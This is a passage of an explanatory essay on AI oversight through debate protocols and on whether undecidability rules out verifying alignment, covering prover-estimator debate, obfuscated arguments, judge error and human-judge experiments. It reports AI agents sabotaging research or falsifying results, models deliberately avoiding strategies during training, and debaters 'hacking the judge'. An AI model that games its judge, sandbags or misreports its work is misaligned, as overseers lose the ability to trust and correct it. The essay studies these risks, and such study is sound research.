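A prover that claimed four combinations would have to send a false expression in step 1. Two different straight lines meet in at most one point, so the random value in step 2 fails to expose a false line with probability at most 1/101. The same applies in step 4, so the lie succeeds with probability at most 2/101. The full proof for PSPACE replaces the sums with "there is" and "for every" and adds steps to keep the expressions simple.

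Step 5 is the problem if a person makes the judgement. Suppose a lawyer decides whether a contract is acceptable based on two clauses, and x and y are each 1 if the contract contains the corresponding clause and 0 if it doesn't. The lawyer can judge all four possible contracts but can't judge one where x is 57 and y is 20. We could calculate a value for that case from the lawyer's four answers, but with 100 clauses the calculation could require 2^100 answers.

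### A question that one prover cannot settle

*The Random Oracle Hypothesis is False* (Chang, Chor and colleagues, 1992) showed that the result itself fails, so no other proof could avoid this step. If an oracle gives random but fixed answers, then with probability 1 there is a problem in PSPACE relative to that oracle that no single prover can settle.

Suppose the oracle answers yes or no to every string of 100 bits, and the question is whether the number of yes answers is odd. A program with little memory can go through all the strings and track whether the count so far is odd or even. A verifier has time to ask about far fewer strings, say a million, so there is at least one string that it asks about with probability at most 8 × 10^−25. Changing the oracle's answer for that string changes the count from odd to even, but the verifier will almost certainly not notice. A prover that convinces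 the verifier of the true claim can therefore use the same strategy to convince it of the false one, so the verifier must be wrong in one of the two cases.

Two debaters can settle this question the same way they count primes. Alice says whether the count is odd or even in each half of the strings, and Bob picks a half. After 100 rounds they disagree about one string, and the judge asks the oracle about it.

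Chang and colleagues prove a similar result for claims that something never occurs. For example, if one in a million passages of a contract is unacceptable, a judge who reads 100 random passages has a 1 in 10,000 chance of finding it, but Bob can point to it. *Separations with Immunity Relative to a Random Oracle in Computational Complexity* (2026) strengthens the result. Relative to a random oracle, some problem of this kind has infinitely many yes cases, but no single-prover protocol works on any infinite subset of them.

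### Debate before a black box

The debate theorem relativises because its proof doesn't depend on how the judge works internally. If the formula contains an oracle query, Alice and Bob still choose the same variables in the same order, and the judge substitutes the values and queries the oracle. If a program queries the oracle during its run, Alice and Bob can still halve the run until one step is left, and the judge needs at most one oracle answer to check that step. So debate settles exactly the problems in PSPACE relative to any oracle, provided the debaters and the judge all have access to it.

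In 2025 the alignment team at the UK AI Security Institute argued that a theorem about interactive proofs has no bearing on AI safety unless it relativises (quoted in Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026, *How to Avoid Debate*). The reason is that we can ask a person questions but can't write a person down as a formula. This is a rule of thumb, not a theorem. Methods that don't relativise work well when a program can do the checking, as it can for a mathematical proof.

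Two larger classes show the same pattern.

| Problems to settle | If the checker is a known program | If the checker can consult any oracle |
|---|---|---|
| PSPACE | One prover | Two competing provers |
| NEXP | Two provers who can't communicate with each other | Two competing provers who can question copies of each other |
| RE | Two provers who share entangled quantum particles | Two competing provers who can point into stored data of any size |

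László Babai, Lance Fortnow and Carsten Lund proved the middle result for known programs. Chang and colleagues showed that it also fails relative to a random oracle. Cross-examination avoids the problem by preventing a debater from changing its answer to one question to fit another. Suppose Alice claims that an exponentially large network can be coloured with three colours so that no two linked nodes match. Bob asks one copy of Alice for the colour of a node and another copy for the colour of a linked node. Neither copy knows what the other was asked, so their answers must come from a single colouring that Alice fixed in advance. If that colouring gives two linked nodes the same colour, Bob can show the judge those two answers.

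The last row goes beyond computability. R is the class of problems that a Turing machine can decide. RE, which is sometimes confused with R, also contains the halting problem, and the pointer protocol shows how a judge with little time could settle it. Alice claims that a program halts, and she stores a table with one row for each step of the run. Bob points to an entry that doesn't follow from the row above, and the judge checks a few neighbouring entries. Alice can supply a correct table if the program halts, but if it never halts, every finite table that ends in a halt contains an error.

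The judge's work stays within a fixed polynomial limit, but Alice's preparation has no limit. The rules define the right winner in every case, but no program can work out in general which side to take, because halting is undecidable.

### A judge who need not be computable

The proof that debate reaches PSPACE relative to any oracle requires two things of human judgement. Each question must have a fixed answer, so that the debaters and the judge are arguing about the same thing, and the judge must be able to get the answer to the one question that remains at the end. The answers don't have to come from a program, so the proof would still work if Penrose were right and human judgement were uncomputable.

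If questions have limited length, a finite table can hold a person's fixed answers, so those answers are computable. That doesn't help a single prover, because the verifier in Shamir's proof has to evaluate a manageable formula for the judgement at values other than 0 and 1, and nobody has such a formula for a person, even if one exists. So the advantage of a relativising proof is mostly practical, because it lets us use a person's judgement without first writing it down.

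The judge by the sealed machine in the valley meets the first demand but not the second. Her final verdict on each machine is fixed, but nobody can get it on request, because she may need unlimited time to reach it. A real person can answer promptly, which meets the second demand, but fails the first because their answer might change from one day to the next or with the debater's phrasing of the question.

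The debaters also have to know a great deal about the judge. In the example with 100-bit strings, Bob can find the false half only by knowing whether the count of yes answers in each half is odd or even. The theorem assumes that optimal debaters have unlimited access to the oracle, but a real AI would have to predict most of the judge's answers. If human judgement were uncomputable over questions of unlimited length, no program could predict all its answers, so uncomputability would still be a problem for the debaters. Predictions that are usually right might still produce good debates, but the theorem doesn't cover that case.

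### One prover when small errors don't matter

Debate relies on the strong assumptions that the two AI systems have equal abilities and that one of them is truthful, as Chen and colleagues point out in a 2026 ICML paper. They ask what a single prover can do when the computation consults an oracle. Barbara, Chiesa and Guan had already proved that no method works efficiently for every such computation, because the result may depend on all of the oracle's answers. But Chen and colleagues found methods for two special cases.

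In the first case, the computation is *robust*, meaning its result stays the same if up to a fraction ε of the oracle's answers change. Suppose an AI reports the result of a computation that would need a lawyer's answers to thousands of questions about a long contract. One version of the protocol works roughly as follows.

1. The AI writes down all the questions and answers and sends a short cryptographic fingerprint of the list, which makes it infeasible to change the list later.
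2. The AI proves, by existing cryptographic methods, that it knows a list with this fingerprint for which the computation gives the reported result. The answers are already on the list, so the proof treats them as ordinary data and doesn't need a formula for the lawyer.
3. The verifier picks entries at random, and the lawyer answers those questions.

Suppose ε is 1%. If more than 1% of the entries are wrong, 500 random checks miss all of them with probability at most 0.99^500, or about 0.7%. If no more than 1% are wrong, robustness guarantees the result is correct anyway. The number of checks depends on ε and not on the length of the contract.

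This version is secure only against provers that can't break the cryptography. Chen and colleagues also give a version that is secure against provers with unlimited computing power. The second version takes more rounds, and it may need more answers from the lawyer if some questions depend on earlier answers.

Chen and colleagues consider robustness a natural requirement, because people make mistakes and a result that depends on a single answer means little. But some important questions do depend on a single answer. For example, a contract with 10,000 passages may be unacceptable because of one of them. They suggest that asking several people and taking the majority could make many tasks robust, but that doesn't save work here. If 101 lawyers judge every passage, there are 1,010,000 answers, and changing 51 of them can reverse the verdict on one passage and therefore on the whole contract.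 The computation is then robust only for ε up to about 1/20,000, so if the number of checks is proportional to 1/ε, roughly 20,000 answers or more must be checked. One lawyer could read the whole contract with half that number. A second debater is much more useful, because it can point to the bad passage.

In the second case, the oracle is a polynomial of low degree, like the expressions in Shamir's proof. The verifier needs only one answer from it, at a random point, because two different polynomials of low degree agree at few points. People's judgements don't come in this form. A standard method can extend a database's entries to such a polynomial, but the polynomial's value at a random point generally depends on every entry, so the verifier needs someone trustworthy to supply that value.

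### How much the judge has to read

In an ordinary debate, the judge may have to read a polynomially long transcript. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) prove in *Debate is efficient with your time* that, for an input of n bits, the judge needs to inspect only about log n bits of the input and transcript. The problems a judge can settle by inspecting at most a fixed multiple of log n bits are exactly those in PSPACE/poly, a class that extends PSPACE by giving the program a polynomial amount of advice that depends only on the input's length.

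The advice may be uncomputable, so PSPACE/poly contains some undecidable problems. For example, suppose the input is a string of n 1s and the question is whether the nth program on a list halts. There is only one such input of each length, so one bit of advice gives the answer.

Their method has the debaters do the judge's work. Suppose the judge's rules form a circuit of m logic gates, each with two inputs.

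1. Alice and Bob hold their debate as usual.
2. Alice writes down the output of every gate in the judge's circuit when it runs on that debate.
3. Bob points to a gate whose output doesn't follow from its inputs, or to the final output if it favours Bob.
4. The judge reads Bob's choice, which takes log₂ m bits, and then the gate's output and its two inputs, which takes three more.

For a circuit of about a million gates, the judge reads 23 bits. No method can do much better if the answer depends on every bit of the input. A judge who inspects k bits, choosing each one based on the earlier ones, can reach fewer than 2^k different positions across all the values those bits could take, so covering n input bits requires inspecting at least log₂ n bits. Letting the judge choose at random saves at most about three bits.

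Brown-Cohen and colleagues say that an input of a million bits needs only around 20 queries, however complex the problem is. That figure is close to the minimum. The upper bound depends on the size of the judge's circuit, and if the circuit has n³ gates, or 10^18, the judge reads about 63 bits. That is still very few, but the number of bits doesn't directly measure a person's time, because someone may need a lot of context to understand a single bit.

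This method needs the judge to be a known program. If the judge is a person, Alice has no list of gates to fill in, and Bob can't point to the gate where the reasoning went wrong. A known program that sometimes consults a person is an easier case, because Bob could point to one of those consultations and the judge could ask the person the same question again. The judge would then have to read the whole question as well as the few extra bits. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open how many queries debate needs when the judge is an opaque system, such as a large language model, or when the protocol includes questions about human values.

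## What do oversight proofs need when judges err and debaters have limits?

The theorems about debate show that a short debate can reach the same answer as a much longer computation that consults a person many times, but they don't show that this answer would be good. The original theorem also assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power, so it has little bearing on debaters who can't find every flaw.

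### The computation that a debate replaces

Let H be the human judge, treated as an oracle whose answer to the same question may vary from day to day. Let M be a set of instructions that sometimes call for the judge's opinion. M(H) is the result of carrying out M in full, with H answering every question. For example, M might consist of asking a lawyer about each of 10,000 passages in a contract and reporting "acceptable" if the lawyer objects to none.

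For debate, M can be the complete tree of arguments. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) describes a computation that produces every possible argument and counterargument and has judges assess the end of every branch. Running it would take too much computation, so a debate follows a single branch. The claim that M(H) would give true answers is a hypothesis.

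In the discussion under *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025), Geoffrey Irving, who co-wrote the original debate proposal, splits the safety argument into two steps. The first is to show that M(H) and anything close to it are safe, and the second is to show that training by debate produces something close to M(H). The PSPACE theorem and its successors address only the second step. If the lawyer always overlooks a certain kind of penalty clause, M(H) approves contracts with that clause, and so does a perfect debate.

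Random mistakes are less of a problem. If the lawyer gives a wrong answer 10% of the time, independently each time, the majority of five answers is wrong less than 1% of the time. Repeating a question doesn't help if the lawyer misunderstands it. M would have to ask other questions that avoid the misunderstanding.

### Letting one debater overturn answers

In May 2025 Irving proposed a protocol based on a weaker premise, that the judge may be wrong on up to a fraction ε of questions and nobody knows which ones. Alice argues for a claim and Bob argues against it. Bob may also replace the judge's answers to up to a fraction ε of all possible questions with any answers he likes. If both debaters have unlimited computing power and play optimally, Alice wins exactly when she has an argument that survives every choice Bob could make.

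Bob can mark the questions that the judge gets wrong and supply the right answers. An argument that succeeds whatever Bob chooses would therefore also succeed before a judge who made no mistakes.

Suppose there are 10,000 equally likely questions and ε is 1%, so Bob can overturn 100 answers. Alice claims that courts usually enforce a certain clause, and she relies on 401 past rulings, with one question about each. If 301 of the answers support her, Bob can reduce that to 201, still a majority, so Alice wins. If 300 support her, he can reduce that to 200 and win. If she relies instead on a chain of 20 steps that all have to be right, Bob needs to overturn only one. The rule protects against false claims, but it also makes many true claims impossible to defend.

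Bob can't list the questions he marks if there are too many possible questions. Irving suggests freezing a copy of Bob at the start and asking it, one question at a time, whether to mark that question. Resetting the copy after each answer keeps its choices consistent, as in cross-examination. Anyone can check that the copy doesn't mark too many by asking it about a random sample of questions. But the copy must have worked out a good strategy before the debate begins, which may be very hard.

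A larger difficulty is that ε depends on how often each question comes up. Suppose 50 of the 10,000 questions involve a confusing double negative, and the judge gets 45 of those wrong and all the others right, an error rate of 0.45%. Debaters who learn to end every debate on a double negative will face a judge who is wrong 90% of the time. We could instead measure ε on the questions that trained debaters ask, since we can observe those. But we would still be assuming that the judge is reliable on them, which is less plausible if winning depends on finding questions the judge gets wrong.

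It is also unclear how to measure ε for questions with no independent answer key. One suggestion in the discussion of the proposal was to raise ε until the system stops making useful progress, then lower it a little. This finds the largest ε that still allows useful progress, but it doesn't show that the judge's error rate is below that value.

### A halting oracle in place of the judge

One commenter tested the proposal by replacing the person with a halting oracle, which is never wrong. Alice and Bob debate whether some program T halts, and ε is a fraction of all programs. Bob can mark every question that bears on T, because those questions are a tiny share of the total. Unless Alice can prove the answer about T herself, she will struggle to win, even though she is right and the oracle would confirm it.

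For example, if there are a million programs and ε is 0.1%, Bob can overturn 1,000 answers, and perhaps only 50 are relevant to T. The objection applies equally to a human expert on a narrow subject whose claims nobody else can check, so it doesn't depend on halting being uncomputable. A low error rate over all questions still allows errors on every question that matters to a particular debate, and a rule that protects against this has to discard good evidence too.

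The objection assumes that Bob chooses his marks after he learns what the debate is about. If he had to choose them beforehand, he could spoil only a small share of debates. The protocol still couldn't guarantee that any particular debate was protected, so it would suit work in which an occasional error does little harm.

### Honest debaters with limited time

In the original theorem, the honest debater may have to simulate an exponentially long computation. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) requires the honest side to win with a reasonable amount of work, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. If M takes T steps and the judge always answers a question the same way, the protocol resembles the one in which Bob points to a faulty gate in the judge's circuit. Alice writes out every step of M and predicts the judge's answer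 wherever M needs one. If Bob disputes a step, checking it takes at most one human answer. The honest side's work grows in proportion to T log T, and the amount of human judgement doesn't grow with T.

If the judge's answers vary, Alice predicts their probabilities instead. Suppose M is a plan for reviewing studies of caffeine and learning, and Alice excludes a study because she expects three quarters of human raters to find a clear flaw in it. If Bob objects, raters look at the study, and Alice wins if the share who find a clear flaw is close enough to three quarters.

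Small errors in these predictions can add up, so the theorem for varying answers uses a number K to bound their effect. If every probability in the judge's answers shifts by at most δ, the probability that M outputs "yes" shifts by at most K × δ. The number of human answers needed grows with K² but not with T. In the contract example, a small shift on each of 10,000 passages changes the result by about 10,000 times as much, so K is about 10,000 and K² is about 100 million. It would be less work for the lawyer to read the whole contract than to give that many answers.

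The constants are also large, so "a constant number of queries" need not mean a small number. Even when K is 1, the published protocol calls for about 20 million human answers to settle one objection. However, the theorem is meant to show how the required resources grow, and a computer-checked version of the proof uses different constants.

A more basic limitation is that Alice has to write out an argument whose every step a person could judge, and this argument may be far longer than the reasoning an AI uses. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* appeals to the extended Church–Turing thesis. If human judgement and the AI's reasoning are both computations, each can simulate the other with at most a polynomial slowdown, so there is an argument that people can judge and that is not exponentially longer than the AI's reasoning. But even a polynomial slowdown can make that argument far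 too long to write out.

The appeal to the thesis also proves less than it seems to. People could in principle check each multiplication inside a neural network, but this would establish only what the network's output is, not that the output is true.

### Flaws that neither side can find

The same essay adds a second oracle to represent the debaters' learned intuitions, which cover what AI systems know but can't explain briefly. This oracle answers "yes", "no" or "I don't know". The essay assumes that people could check any "yes" or "no" by working through a longer series of steps.

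This suggests that Alice need not write out her whole argument. Suppose it has 1,000 steps that rely on intuition, and each would take 1,000 steps to justify to a person, making a million in full. Alice could write only those first 1,000 steps, let Bob choose a doubtful one, and then write out the 1,000 steps that justify it.

The shortcut fails if Bob doesn't know which step to choose. Beth Barnes described this as the problem of *obfuscated arguments* in 2020, after it came up in debates between people. Her example uses a 600-digit number N that is the product of two large secret primes. A fast test shows that N isn't prime, but nobody knows an efficient way to find its factors. Alice nevertheless claims that N is prime. She divides the numbers from 2 to the square root of N into ten ranges and claims, for each range, that it contains no factor. Bob knows that one of these ten claims is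 false, but neither debater knows which. If he guesses, Alice divides the chosen range into ten again, and he would have to guess correctly about 300 times in a row to find a factor.

With unlimited computing power Bob would simply factor N, which is why the original theorem doesn't run into this problem.

One idea was to let Bob test Alice on a similar problem whose solution he already knows. He could multiply two primes and ask a fresh copy of Alice about the ranges. If she claims to know that a range contains no factor when it does, he has caught her. But for some hard problems, nobody knows how to make up a typical example together with its solution. A commenter also pointed out that the fresh copy could say "I don't know".

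### Prover-estimator debate

In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025), Alice, the prover, makes a claim, and Bob, the estimator, now gives a probability that it is true instead of having to find the flaw. They then go through several rounds.

1. Alice breaks the current claim into subclaims that would settle it.
2. Bob gives probabilities for the subclaims, including how likely they are to be true or false together.
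3. A fixed rule calculates what these probabilities imply for the current claim. Alice gains if the result differs from Bob's earlier estimate in the direction she predicted, and loses if it differs in the other direction.
4. Alice chooses a subclaim, which becomes the current claim for the next round.

In the last round, a human answer replaces Bob's new probabilities. The stakes rise each round, so an honest Alice who catches Bob late still gains overall.

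In the factoring example, Bob can say that exactly one of the ten subclaims is false and that each is equally likely to be the false one. He therefore gives each a 90% chance of being true, which is consistent with giving Alice's main claim no chance at all. If Alice picks a subclaim and says that 90% is too low, she is right nine times out of ten and gains 0.1 each time, but she loses 0.9 the other time. On average she gains

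0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.

Bob hasn't found the factor, but his uncertainty is accurate, so Alice can't profit from her lie.

But Bob can treat a correct argument this way too. Suppose Alice presents a correct proof with 100 steps. Bob says that exactly one step is wrong, gives each a 99% chance of being right, and concludes that the proof fails. Alice knows that every step is right, but Bob's estimate for any step she picks is off by only one percentage point.

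The protocol therefore guarantees a reward only for honest arguments that are *stable*. Suppose random errors corrupt the true answers to an argument's subclaims, in any way that makes each answer wrong with probability at most ε. The argument is ρ-stable if, for every ε, such errors change its conclusion with probability at most ρ × ε. For the 100-step proof, ρ is 100, because a 1% chance of error in each step can be arranged so that exactly one step is always wrong. If two thirds of a large set of studies support a drug, reversing the majority requires overturning a quarter of the supporting studies, so ρ is 4.

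Unstable arguments make the protocol less useful but not unsafe, since Alice gets little reward for them whether they are true or false. Barnes, commenting on the 2025 version, did not think the protocol solved the examples that had originally motivated her, because the difficulty had always been telling certain honest arguments from obfuscated ones. Brown-Cohen and colleagues have since changed the definition of stability to correct an error in the main theorem. It now uses each subclaim's overall probability instead of its probability given the earlier subclaims.

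### An estimator that exists but that nobody can construct

The proof that Alice can't profit from lying depends on Bob having suitable probabilities. It shows that a fairly small circuit with access to Alice's strategy produces them. To build the circuit, the proof starts with even odds and adjusts them whenever some test based on Alice's strategy can distinguish Bob's probabilities from the true answers. But these adjustments require the true answers, which take exponential time to compute, and the paper's appendix says this algorithm "cannot be run".

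A good estimator exists, but the proof gives no practical way to find one, just as the lookup table for a human life exists without helping anyone predict a person. *Computational Complexity Theory*, a list of open problems from the UK AI Security Institute, suggests that the exponential-time algorithm is probably necessary for the proof and asks for natural assumptions that would avoid it. Developers would have to hope that ordinary training finds a good enough Bob. For this reason, *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) argues that oversight research should centre on what models can learn, not only on which answers a debate can certify.

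The circuit's size also includes a factor of 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims in each round. For ten subclaims, this factor is about a billion.

A newer protocol, from *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026), avoids both problems because Bob doesn't have to judge whether any subclaim is true. Alice states which subclaims are true, and Bob can object that her conclusion is too sensitive to small errors. If he doesn't object, he picks a subclaim at random, with probabilities calculated from the structure of the argument, and the debate continues with that subclaim.

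Suppose Alice says that 66 of 99 studies support her conclusion. If the conclusion is false, at least 17 of those 66 statements must be false, so picking one at random finds a false one at least a quarter of the time. If she says that 50 of 99 support it, one error would reverse the result, and Bob wins by pointing that out. In a debate with five levels and ρ = 4, a single run can miss a lie up to 1,023 times in 1,024, but about 4,700 runs catch it with 99% probability. The full tree would have 99^5, or about 9.5 billion, endpoints.

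This guarantee holds for each individual question, whereas the one for prover-estimator debate holds only on average. Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do much better if it treats human judgement as a black box. If every level of an argument has a sensitivity of at least ρ, then over d levels Bob and the judge must together consult human judgement at least about ρ^d times, counting the answers that Bob predicts for himself.

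### A safety case that leaves out values

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use. Buhl and colleagues sketch one for an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage that research, for example by reporting false results. They argue that debate training would make the agent answer correctly except in a small fraction of cases, that continued training would keep it that way, and that a few errors would be tolerable in this setting. They don't think anyone can make this argument convincingly yet. The gaps include the quality of human answers, the stability of arguments, and the possibility that a model deliberately avoids good strategies during training so that the training won't reinforce them.

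The sketch covers only conceptual and empirical questions about AI research that don't involve value judgements. This restriction makes the premise about M(H) easier to defend, because Buhl and colleagues expect human judges to have less systematic bias on these questions. It also means a completed version of the case wouldn't show that debate can teach an AI what people value.

Better judges would not be enough to extend the safety case to values. An error rate makes sense only if there is a right answer that the judge can miss. If a person's considered verdict defines what is good for them, it can't be wrong in this sense, and the premise becomes that M(H) is the verdict that should count. That premise raises the same disputes about idealized judges, including how long they should reflect and by which route. Debate could still help with the factual part of a decision, such as whether a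 housing policy would lower rents, but the safety case doesn't address whether lower rents justify the loss of a park.

### What experiments have measured

No experiment can test M(H) directly on hard questions, because nobody can run M in full, but researchers can measure how often judges are right after a debate. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) measured this in five experiments with 507 people in total, reported in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. The questions were about ten little-known scientific and technological developments, and each had one true and one false answer. Roughly half the judges started with a mistaken belief about the general topic. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 each argued for one answer, in three turns of at most 100 words.

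| Method | Correct before | Correct after | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate, one human judge | 41.3% | 57.6% | 0.028 |
| One AI adviser arguing for an assigned answer | 51.3% | 48.8% | 1.0 |
| Debate, several human judges with weighted votes | 45.8% | 65.3% | 0.028 |

Debate helped the judges, but a single adviser did not. Still, a judge who is wrong on 42% of questions is only 8 percentage points better than a coin flip and very far from an ε of 1%. Real oversight might use better-trained judges and narrower questions than these short debates did. When the judges answered a question related to the one debated, their accuracy rose from 50.6% to 58.4%, but the p-value was 1.0, so this is no evidence that the improvement carries over.

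Results for AI judges were mixed. In one comparison, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though that fall was not statistically significant. Voting and discussion among several AI judges did not help significantly. In panels of similar AI judges, a minority that started out right gave up its answer more often than a minority that started out wrong corrected itself. Adding judges removes random errors but does not reliably remove errors they share.

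The debaters in that experiment had no training in how to win. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) reports that models trained through debate, with a weaker AI as the judge, exploited the judge's mistakes less than models given ordinary training on an AI judge's feedback. But it also describes "hacking the judge" as the default outcome of debate training unless developers restrict the players. This supports the worry that a judge's error rate on ordinary questions is a poor guide to its error rate on the questions that trained debaters will choose.

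The same paper warns that tasks involving value judgements may behave differently. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) had models debate subjective questions and studied how the models' prior beliefs affected the debates, but its design could not measure whether the judges were right.

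## Does undecidability rule out verifying that an AI is aligned?

Debate and similar methods check an AI's answers one at a time, whereas verification aims to prove that a system will never misbehave. Several papers since 2021 argue that computability theory makes such a proof impossible for advanced AI. The theorem they rely on is correct, but it rules out only a checker that works for every possible program, and developers may not need one.

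### Rice's theorem

Rice's theorem is about what programs do, as opposed to how someone wrote them. It applies to any property that meets two conditions.

1. The property depends only on the function that the program computes. If two programs give the same outputs for the same inputs, and run forever on the same inputs, then either both have the property or neither does.
2. At least one program has the property and at least one doesn't.

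No program can decide, for every program, whether that program has such a property, for example "never outputs a threat." This result doesn't cover "has fewer than 100 lines," which fails the first condition and which anyone can check by counting.

To apply this to AI, suppose a perfect checker could determine whether any given AI will ever send a fraudulent email. For any program p and input x, we can build an AI that does the following.

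1. It runs p on x in isolation, without sending anything.
2. If p stops, it sends a fraudulent email.

This AI sends the email if and only if p halts on x, so the checker's answer would show whether p halts on x. Since this works for every p and x, the checker would solve the halting problem and therefore can't exist. *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) gives this proof with an operation that harms people as the second step.

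*On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) adapts the self-referential program Q from the halting proof. It describes an AI that contains a copy of the checker, runs the checker on its own code and then does the opposite of what the checker predicts.

Alfonseca and colleagues state Rice's theorem too broadly, as covering any non-trivial property of a Turing machine. Fox (2024), in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, objects that the theorem can't in general settle whether a machine's traits are decidable. A trait such as using little electricity doesn't depend only on the function computed, so its undecidability would need a separate proof. The email argument is such a proof, so Fox's objection doesn't make a perfect checker for fraudulent emails possible.

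### Five conclusions from the same theorem

Alfonseca and colleagues conclude that nobody can guarantee the containment of a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any person. Their theorem covers arbitrary programs, so they also assume that a superintelligence must be able to simulate any program on any input. The Max Planck Society's press release correctly reports that no single algorithm can determine whether an AI would do harm, but its headline, *We wouldn’t be able to control superintelligent machines*, is a much stronger claim.

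Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025) draw nearly the opposite lesson in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*. They say that developers should build systems from parts already proved to be aligned, since nobody can check arbitrary systems.

Agarwal (2026) argues in *No Certificate for Alignment* that no certification method can be at once sound (never approving a misaligned system), complete (never rejecting an aligned one), and tractable (finishing in polynomial time).

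*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) makes the most sweeping claim, that no AI can be both genuinely general and certifiably safe while it keeps developing.

Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, uses such results as one step in a broader argument that nobody can solve alignment once and for all. Großmann accepts that they are worst-case results and don't show that every system is hard to verify, but considers the worst case appropriate for anyone who wants "general guarantees". That phrase can mean that one method provides a guarantee for every system, which Rice's theorem rules out, or that a guarantee covers every situation one system could meet, which the theorem doesn't rule out.

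### Choosing which program to check

In a reply to Alfonseca and colleagues, *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) points out that people can prove Pythagoras' theorem even though no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement. Similarly, engineers study particular programs. They can write a program with a proof in mind and reject any program they can't prove safe, even if some of the rejected ones would have been harmless.

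An AI's ability to simulate every program doesn't change this. For example, a program that runs any other program in isolation and prints "finished" if it stops can never send a fraudulent email, because it has no means of sending email.

The difficulty returns if the AI acts on the results. Suppose a user asks an AI agent to run a program and delete the company's backups when it finishes. Whether this leads to harm depends on whether the program halts. The proof by Alfonseca and colleagues has this form, with a fixed AI that receives p and x as input. So even for one particular AI, it can be undecidable which inputs lead to harm, and CSER's distinction between arbitrary and particular programs isn't a complete answer. CSER also suggests designing the AI so that it doesn't run arbitrary subroutines. A less drastic solution is to have the agent ask for permission before it deletes any backup,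 so that nobody has to predict whether the user's program halts.

This solution generalises. Suppose a program J can always determine whether an action is acceptable, given everything that has happened so far. We can then have J check each action of any AI before it happens, replacing unacceptable actions with a harmless default. Melo and colleagues propose a filter of this kind. A short proof shows that the guarded AI never takes an action that J rejects. If the original AI was safe, J never intervenes, so the guarded version does the same things more slowly.

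Every safe AI therefore has an equivalent that is easy to prove safe, even if no checker could recognise the original as safe. As long as J exists, the designer loses only time because of Rice's theorem. This does not show that anyone can write J. The method works only for rules that forbid actions. A requirement such as "always reply eventually" needs another kind of proof, because an AI can break it without ever taking a forbidden action.

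CSER's picture of engineers reasoning about their own code fits trained neural networks less well, because nobody writes a network's weights by hand and training doesn't produce a proof along with them. A developer who rejected everything without a proof would have to reject today's large language models. This is a serious practical problem, but it would exist even if the halting problem were decidable.

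### A computer with one gigabyte of memory

Rice's theorem assumes unlimited memory, which real computers don't have. A computer with M bits of memory has only 2^M possible states, so if it gets no new input, it must stop or start repeating itself within 2^M steps. Its behaviour is therefore decidable.

One gigabyte is eight billion bits, so the number of possible states is

2^(8 × 10^9), or about 10^(2.4 × 10^9).

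This number has 2.4 billion digits. A computer running at a billion billion steps per second since the Big Bang would have completed about 4 × 10^35 steps, a number with 36 digits.

Melo and colleagues say that checking a computer takes a much larger computer, which would need a still larger one to check it. To check whether a program halts on a machine with one gigabyte of memory, a second gigabyte is enough to count the steps, so the problem is time rather than memory. They suggest keeping the number of cases to around 2^80, rather than 2^1,000,000. A machine that checked 10^18 cases per second would get through 2^80 in two weeks, but even ten bytes of memory have that many possible states.

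Finite memory therefore makes the question decidable, but no easier in practice. But a proof can establish that a system is safe without going through every state individually. The proof for the guarded AI covers all its states at once, regardless of how much memory it has.

If the self-referential AI has a time limit T, it can only defeat checkers that finish within T, because it has to finish running the checker before it can do the opposite of what the checker predicts. *Free Agency and Determinism* describes a similar argument by the physicist Seth Lloyd that a program can predict every decision other programs make within time T, but that any general method for doing so must sometimes take longer than T. This limit matters little to a developer, who can spend a month checking an AI that takes a second to act. The number of possible inputs is a much bigger obstacle.

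### Finite systems of any size

Gumbau Mezquita uses a theorem that Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950 to argue that undecidability returns even in a finite world. The theorem concerns statements in first-order logic, which use "for every" and "there is" to describe how the objects in a domain are related. Trakhtenbrot proved that no program can confirm all the statements that are true in every finite domain.

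The proof uses the halting problem again. For any Turing machine, we can write a statement that describes a grid with one row for each moment and one column for each square of the tape. According to the statement, the machine starts in the first row, follows its rules from each row to the next and eventually halts. If the machine halts, a large enough finite grid makes the statement true. If it runs forever, the statement is false in every finite domain. A program that could confirm every statement that is false in all finite domains could therefore confirm, for every machine that runs forever, that it never halts.

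Gumbau Mezquita treats each finite domain as a possible hardware configuration and each statement as a safety requirement. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that safety is decidable for one fixed configuration. The theorem applies only if the guarantee has to cover configurations of every finite size.

If a developer limits configurations to 10^50 bits, there are finitely many to consider and the question is decidable again, though far too large for brute force. Even without a limit, Trakhtenbrot's theorem rules out only a single method for all requirements. It extends Rice's theorem to finite domains but, like Rice's, doesn't rule out particular proofs, and these can cover every size. The standard proof that a sorting program works covers lists of any length, and the proof for the guarded AI holds for any amount of memory.

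Gumbau Mezquita adds that checking can be PSPACE-hard for a single fixed configuration, and infers that if P differs from PSPACE, some requirements have no checking method faster than exponential time. But that assumption rules out only polynomial-time methods.

The same paper also applies Rice's theorem to AI systems that rewrite themselves, showing that no algorithm can determine, for every such system, whether its next rewrite will preserve its safety. The paper concludes that developers can certify lasting safety only for systems that eventually stop changing what they do.

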